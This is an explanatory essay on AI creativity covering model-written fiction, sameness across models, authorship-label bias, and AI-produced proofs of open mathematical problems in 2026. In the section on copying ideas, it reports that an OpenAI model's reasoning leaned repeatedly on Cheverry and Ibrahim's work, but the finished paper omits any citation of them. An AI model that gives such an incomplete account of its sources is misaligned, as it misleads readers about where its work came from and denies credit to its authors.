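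Phrases with more unusual wording were more likely to count as creative, but about 91% of the judgements on the most unusual quarter were negative. Most phrases in any story are ordinary, and the writers judged only about 7% of all the rated phrases to be new, so the most unusual wording apparently did only a little better than average. Measuring unusual wording also missed many good phrases, since about a quarter of those that writers called creative had less unusual wording than the average phrase. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as a vivid metaphor that also foreshadows what is to come.

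In the OLMo models' passages, the more unusual a phrase was, the less likely it was to fit its context, a pattern not found in the human passages. A person who writes something unusual generally has a reason connected with the rest of the story, but there was often no such reason behind the models' unusual phrases.

In a smaller test, four writers judged ten passages, five by GPT-5 and five by Claude 4.1, both released in 2025. The odds that a phrase would count as creative were about half those for human writing, and no better than for the far weaker OLMo models. One GPT-5 character says his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but the writers did not think it belonged in the passage. Ten passages are too few for a firm conclusion, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

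*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) points to the same weakness in measures of novelty. It tried two ways of making a small model's stories less predictable, and both produced so many broken stories that they failed a minimum standard set in advance. If a judge prefers the predictable stories, this may only mean that the judge prefers stories that make sense.

These results support Boden's requirement that the ideas in a new combination be linked in an intelligible way, since a phrase can be absent from trillions of tokens just because nobody had a use for it.

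### A river, mostly

A story may seem fresh on its own but much less so to someone who has read a hundred from the same model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models gave similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and nearly all the answers seemed to fall into two groups, describing time as either a river or a weaver.

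The main evidence was a score for how similar two answers are in meaning. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and two identical lists score 1. For most requests, answers from the same model scored above 0.8 on average, while pairs of answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is much too easy, because two answers to the same request will share a topic, a length and a tone whoever writes them. When they paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity score was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs from the same request in the 2025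 data. Some sameness therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant answer and many rare ones, rather than two groups. In 2026, a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. A river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the models of the 2025 study. They don't claim that the newer answers are diverse, but the models already produce rarer metaphors, so they may not need retraining to produce more of them. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling images made its answers more varied and reduced the share of the most common idea, though it did not reliably increase the number of different ideas.

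The comparison with people is still largely missing. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors, and people asked for a metaphor about time might choose it nearly as often. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer a few of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the replies. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers to the same requests, and found that the sameness generally appears across languages.

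Even if a typical person were no more inventive than a typical model, repetition by models would affect more stories. A novelist who keeps returning to the same image affects only her own readers, but when millions of people ask a handful of models for ideas, an image the models often produce can turn up in a great many stories.

It is less certain that help from AI has this effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), whom Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found that writers who could get ideas from a model wrote stories that were individually more creative but more alike. Both can be true. Suppose ten writers would have had ten different ideas, four of them dull, and the four with dull ideas all adopt the same good suggestion from a model. Each of their stories improves, but the group now has seven ideas instead of ten, which a reader rating the stories one at a time would not notice.

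Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse when more than 800 people looked at earlier ideas before brainstorming their own. Those who saw many ideas from ChatGPT came up with ideas that were more varied as a group but no better. The two experiments used different tasks, and people in the second saw a mixture of human and generated ideas. The effect may depend on whether a model's suggestion replaces a writer's own idea or is one of several she sees before she has to come up with her own.

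### The same story with a different label

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the text the same and changing what they tell readers about its author. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, at first reported no meaningful effect, but changed their minds with more evidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed a model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.7.

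Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect judgements of passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes swapping the labels. Among 556 people, the labels shifted judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human work, with a standardised effect size of 0.28, conventionally considered small. Among 13 AI models, the labels shifted judgements by 34.3 points, with an effect size of 0.70.

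*Know Your Author* (June 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But the study had only about 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a 6.2% reduction, which would be about 0.3 points on a rating of 4.72. The low rating for unlabelled stories is harder to explain, and may be chance.

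False labels also let researchers separate the effect of the label from the quality of the writing. In research published in August 2026 and described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and some received the wrong information about the author. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher but still valued human authorship more. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that they also struggled to tell ChatGPT's stories from those written by people.

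Labelling a story as AI-written may affect how readers rate it more than how much money and time they will spend on it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the beginning of a story and then asked how much money and time they would give up to read the rest. Those who thought it was by AI rated it lower but were willing to give up about as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts might allow some training as fair use if developers prominently disclose that the output comes from AI. But this disclosure would not protect authors from much competition if it lowers ratings by only a few per cent and hardly affects what people will pay.

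### Prejudice or a judgement about how the work came about

A reader who finds the same sentences clumsier because she thinks a machine wrote them is letting the label distort her reading. She isn't making that mistake if she values the work less because of how it came about, as Dutton's listener does. She might care, for example, that nobody lived through what the story describes or meant anything by it.

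When people explain why they withhold the word "creative", they mostly mention facts of this kind. *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* combined interviews with a survey of a representative sample of Italians, who saw or heard human and generated works. They often found the generated works technically skilled and aesthetically convincing, but rarely called them fully creative. Micalizzi attributes this to a view of creativity as closely tied to human intention, emotion and lived experience. These people apparently accept something like the agency condition. Their responses are better evidence of how people use the word "creative" than counts of the phrase "AI creates", but they cannot show that the condition is correct.

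The experiments by Raj and colleagues partly support this explanation, because the label lowered ratings at least in part by making the writing seem less authentic. But if lived experience were all that mattered, the label should lower ratings much less for a story about robots than for a first-person poem about regret. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that the researchers varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were human, and that the label lowered ratings throughout. A penalty that depends so little on what the text is about looks more like a general dislike of AI.

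The results from the AI judges in Haverals's study support the same conclusion. Haverals suggests that the judges absorbed a human bias in training, partly from the preferences that developers use to adjust them. If so, they mark down text labelled as AI-written out of habit, and some human readers may do the same.

Both explanations are probably true, for different readers and even for the same reader answering different questions. Researchers could separate them by telling a third group that a ghostwriter wrote the story in an afternoon, from someone else's outline and without caring about it. If this lowered ratings as much as saying that AI wrote the story, readers would be objecting to how the story was made, whoever made it. If only the AI label lowered ratings, the difference would be hard to call anything but prejudice.

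## Proofs of open problems found by AI in 2026

Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can check it step by step, whereas readers may never agree on which of two stories is better. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

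### What the conjecture states

A unique game is a puzzle in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and every constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* can each be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with counting wrapping round from 4 to 0. The constraints are *b* = *a* + 1, *c* = *b* + 1 and *c* = *a* + 2. If *a* is 0, then *b* is 1, *c* is 2 and all three constraints hold. If a puzzle has a solution that satisfies every constraint, finding one is always easy, because one can pick a value for one variable, use the constraints to work out the others, and try another value if this leads to a contradiction.

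If the third constraint is *c* = *a* + 3 instead, at most two of the three can hold, and nothing in the puzzle shows which one to give up. In a puzzle with a million constraints, of which 1% have to fail, following the constraints soon leads to errors. The conjecture is that for any small numbers ε and δ, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most a share δ can. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) If this is true, even someone who knows that 99% of the constraints can hold together has no fast way to make more than 1% of them hold, unless every problem in that class has a fast method. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture matters beyond puzzles because,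 for many optimisation problems, it would make even a slightly better approximation than the standard one NP-hard.

### A new code

Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into it. Here, a solvable logic puzzle must become a game in which nearly all the constraints can hold, and an unsolvable one must become a game in which hardly any can. Such translations usually encode each answer to the logic puzzle as a long table, which the constraints spot-check. A table that encodes a real answer must pass nearly every check, while other tables must usually fail. The best-known code, the long code, records the correct reply to every possible yes-or-no question about an answer. With ten possible answers, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries.

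Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The construction was recursive, and the code was different from both the long code and the more compact short code.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the code works. A decoder produces each short answer from a much longer string of bits. A check changes some of the bits at random. These changes rarely affect the decoded answer, so honest tables nearly always pass, but they often affect sums of many bits, so tables that depend on such sums fail. For example, suppose a much simpler decoder reports whether most of 101 random bits are 1s. Flipping one bit changes the majority only if the other 100 are evenly split, which has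 a probability of about 8%, but it always changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The actual code begins with a small quadratic formula and nests copies of the construction inside one another.

The code lets the rest of the proof use an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra unchanged. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated checks for the same purpose but could not fit them into a complete proof. The model kept the simpler checks and changed the noise.

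### Why the proof was new

If nobody had proved the conjecture, the model cannot have copied a whole proof from its training data. A problem's being open is unusually good evidence that no earlier proof exists, because the people most likely to know of one have been looking for it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, first thought a message about a possible solution was a joke. When the rumours persisted, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The proof is therefore historically creative in Boden's terms. Historical creativity is much harder to establish for a metaphor, because nobody records which metaphors people have tried and failed to find.

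However, this evidence depends on the list of open problems being accurate. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. It is very unlikely that the Unique Games Conjecture had already been solved, because far more people were working on it and would have known.

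Two systems can also prove the same result independently. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that calculating a quantity called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating the similar-looking determinant. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The two proofs give different lower bounds, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), so one is unlikely to be a copy of the other.

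An open problem solved by a model also gives evidence of value, the other half of the standard definition of creativity, because people had already decided that the problem was worth solving. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) discusses an earlier group of OpenAI results, including one on a problem Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. He wrote that he felt the importance of such questions "in my bones".

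### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The Lean version of the Unique Games proof fills 475 files and also proves several of the earlier theorems it depends on, including the one by Khot, Minzer and Safra. Taste plays no part in whether the proof is accepted, but someone still has to read the formal statement to see whether it means what mathematicians intended. Johan Commelin, who directs a large library of Lean proofs, stresses this in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Xie's survey found that the Unique Games version covers the full conjecture. OpenAI withdrew three other papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign.

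Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and many complained about the papers. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI and found its citations often irrelevant. The mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss found novel ideas in a paper on tilings but called it unnecessarily hard to read. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, thought several papers in his field were too vague to count as proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a common view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding.

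A badly written proof can still be original. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 he checked every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad and still could not tell his adviser what the idea was. He understood it only years later, when he helped write a different proof. Fortnow's colleague Gasarch says that Claude has already produced a more readable version of the Unique Games proof.

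### Known techniques and new parts

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) accepts that AI is combining known ideas but thinks this "is not a problem". He jokes that most mathematicians, by contrast, come up with new ideas and write them up well.

A result from May 2026 is a clear case of combination. In 1946, Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are integers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI explains that its model disproved the conjecture with ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies more general number systems of this kind. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though people substantially improved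 on it within weeks.

Xie found the same pattern throughout the October papers. For instance, one paper used a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a fixed amount to settle a famous question in group theory. Boden requires an intelligible link between the ideas in a new combination. This requirement is very strict in a proof, because one bad link invalidates the whole argument. Language models can write a new phrase that does not belong in its story, whereas a theorem must belong in a proof to help prove anything.

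The Unique Games proof does more than combine known results. Håstad's work, the theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra and several other ingredients were known, but Xie found no precedent for the new code. This finding is provisional because Xie used Claude to read the papers and search the literature, and the search could have missed an obscure source. But Moshkovitz, who knew the field well, independently reached the same conclusion. The code also seems to meet Kronfeldner's standard of partial independence just as well as Kekulé's ring does.

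Some other papers come closer to copying ideas. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. In the summary for a proof about electrically charged particles, the model refers six times to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Their method resembles the one in the proof, but the finished paper never mentions them. Courts look for this kind of evidence, which combines access with resemblance. Copyright does not protect a mathematical method, but a scholar who did this would be expected to apologise and add the citation. Xie nevertheless considers other parts of the proof new.

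The models' methods also combine search with invention. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how instances of an Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing. They looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. Turturean chose the problem, built the system they worked in, edited a model's first draft, and takes responsibility for the paper's correctness. Turturean therefore fits Moruzzi's description of an author as someone who can answer for the work, although the models produced the mathematics. Whether the models deserve credit in the same sense as a person depends on the agency condition.

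OpenAI's model needed even less direction. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the model's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Nobody had asked it to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Xie, the model was working on a related question about approximation and took up the conjecture as a step towards answering it.

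OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. But the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted, as Fortnow notes, so the published proofs are a selection of its best work.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

In August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that the most notable results by language models tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, 2026). One of OpenAI's October results, about invariant subspaces, is of this kind. Rotating a globe moves most lines through its centre but leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The axis is also hyperinvariant, which means that every operation that commutes with the rotation leaves it in place too. (Two operations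 commute if their order makes no difference.) OpenAI's model constructed an operation on an infinite-dimensional space that has no hyperinvariant subspace, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space.

In Xie's outline of the argument, if the operation had such a subspace, one could give almost every point of an auxiliary system a whole number that would have to fall when the system moved one step. But the movement only rearranges the points, so the share of points with each number cannot change. Similarly, pupils who swap numbered cards among themselves cannot all end up with a lower number. Xie provisionally classes this construction as new.

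Gowers's pattern no longer holds for all the major results. The proof of Valiant's conjecture shows that no small calculation of the permanent exists, which a single example could not establish. In November, Anthropic's models also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about infinitely many numbers. Aaronson announced the proof under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

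### Whether any proof changed the rules

Transformational creativity requires a change in the rules. For proofs, it is more useful to ask whether they break with their field's assumptions about how to attack a problem than whether they change the rules of logic. None of these proofs changes the rules of logic, which is why Lean accepts them, but the same is true of nearly every great human proof. Requiring such a change would leave mathematics with almost no transformational creativity.

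The best candidate may be a proof about colouring the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are too few by constructing a finite set of points that can't be coloured this way with four. OpenAI's model showed that five are too few without constructing such a set. Roughly speaking, it proved that if a colouring with a given number of colours exists, so does one with the same number whose coloured regions are regular enough to measure. It then ruled out such regular colourings with five colours. Xie notes that mathematicians had thought regular colourings might require a different number of colours from colourings in general.

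The Unique Games proof is less radical, because it keeps the familiar plan of translating a hard problem with a code and a test. It is exploratory creativity with an important new part. But in one respect the model is closer to Schoenberg than AlphaGo Zero was. It drew on the literature about the earlier codes and then took a different approach, whereas AlphaGo Zero had never learned the conventions of human Go.

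Gasarch suggests a sharper version of the test. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a whole class of techniques can never settle a certain question, so anyone who settles it must use a technique outside that class. One such question is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow says that none of the October results brings a solution to P versus NP any closer. Xie also found no new conjecture or foundational theory in the 38 groups of papers that the survey covered. This is weak evidence about what models can do, since OpenAI gave its model problems to solve and did not ask for theories.

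A change of rules also requires people to adopt it. Xie has already used a lemma from one October paper to prove another theorem about circuits. Moshkovitz expects to learn from the Unique Games proof, but she thinks there may be a more natural one. If someone finds it, researchers might have little use for the strange code.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A model trained only to imitate text gets its lowest error by predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. For problems with checkable answers, developers can add another kind of training. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training changes the weights in this direction:

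change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · slope of log *p*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* passes the check and 0 if it fails, *r̄* is the average over all attempts, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the whole attempt. The slope is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so the factor *r*ᵢ − *r̄* is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Training therefore makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every factor is 0 and the model learns nothing. This is one reason to begin with a model that has already learned from human text.

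The formula contains no human solution, so a valid argument that nobody has used before receives the same reward as a familiar one. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games, regardless of what people thought of its moves. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model trained this way starts by learning from human writing, and its proofs rely heavily on human theorems.

Training a model on such a reward does not encourage qualities that the program does not check. A proof checker does not assess clear writing or fair citation, both of which mathematicians found missing from the October papers. The model may have learned mainly to be correct, although a hurried release could also explain these faults. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

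### What the gap means for art

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Some of this gap may come from measurement, because without a checker people also find it harder to agree on how well a model has done. But there is good reason to expect a real difference, because during training a program can check thousands of a model's attempts to prove a theorem, whereas no program can judge whether a poem is good.

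Developers can use people's preferences instead, but these are a much poorer signal. General readers, for instance, hardly agree on which of two passages is better. A reward based on one reader would train the model to match that reader's taste, and an average over many readers would favour writing that few people dislike. Expert readers agree more, but their time is expensive and they judge new work partly by the standards of existing work. Early listeners might have rated Schoenberg's music poorly because of the change that made it important.

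Models may still be able to make good art. Expert readers more often than not preferred the passages of fine-tuned models to those of trained writers, although no program had checked literary quality. But those models were imitating authors whose complete works they had learned from. Without a reliable way to reward successful departures from existing work, a model has to depend more on the examples it was given. The complaint that models take their achievements from other people is therefore stronger for art than for mathematics, even when the same model produces both.

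Some artistic requirements are easy to check. A program could confirm in a fraction of a second that a novel avoids the letter *e*, as Perec's does, and a model could be trained to pass that test. But a dull novel without the letter would pass as easily as a good one.
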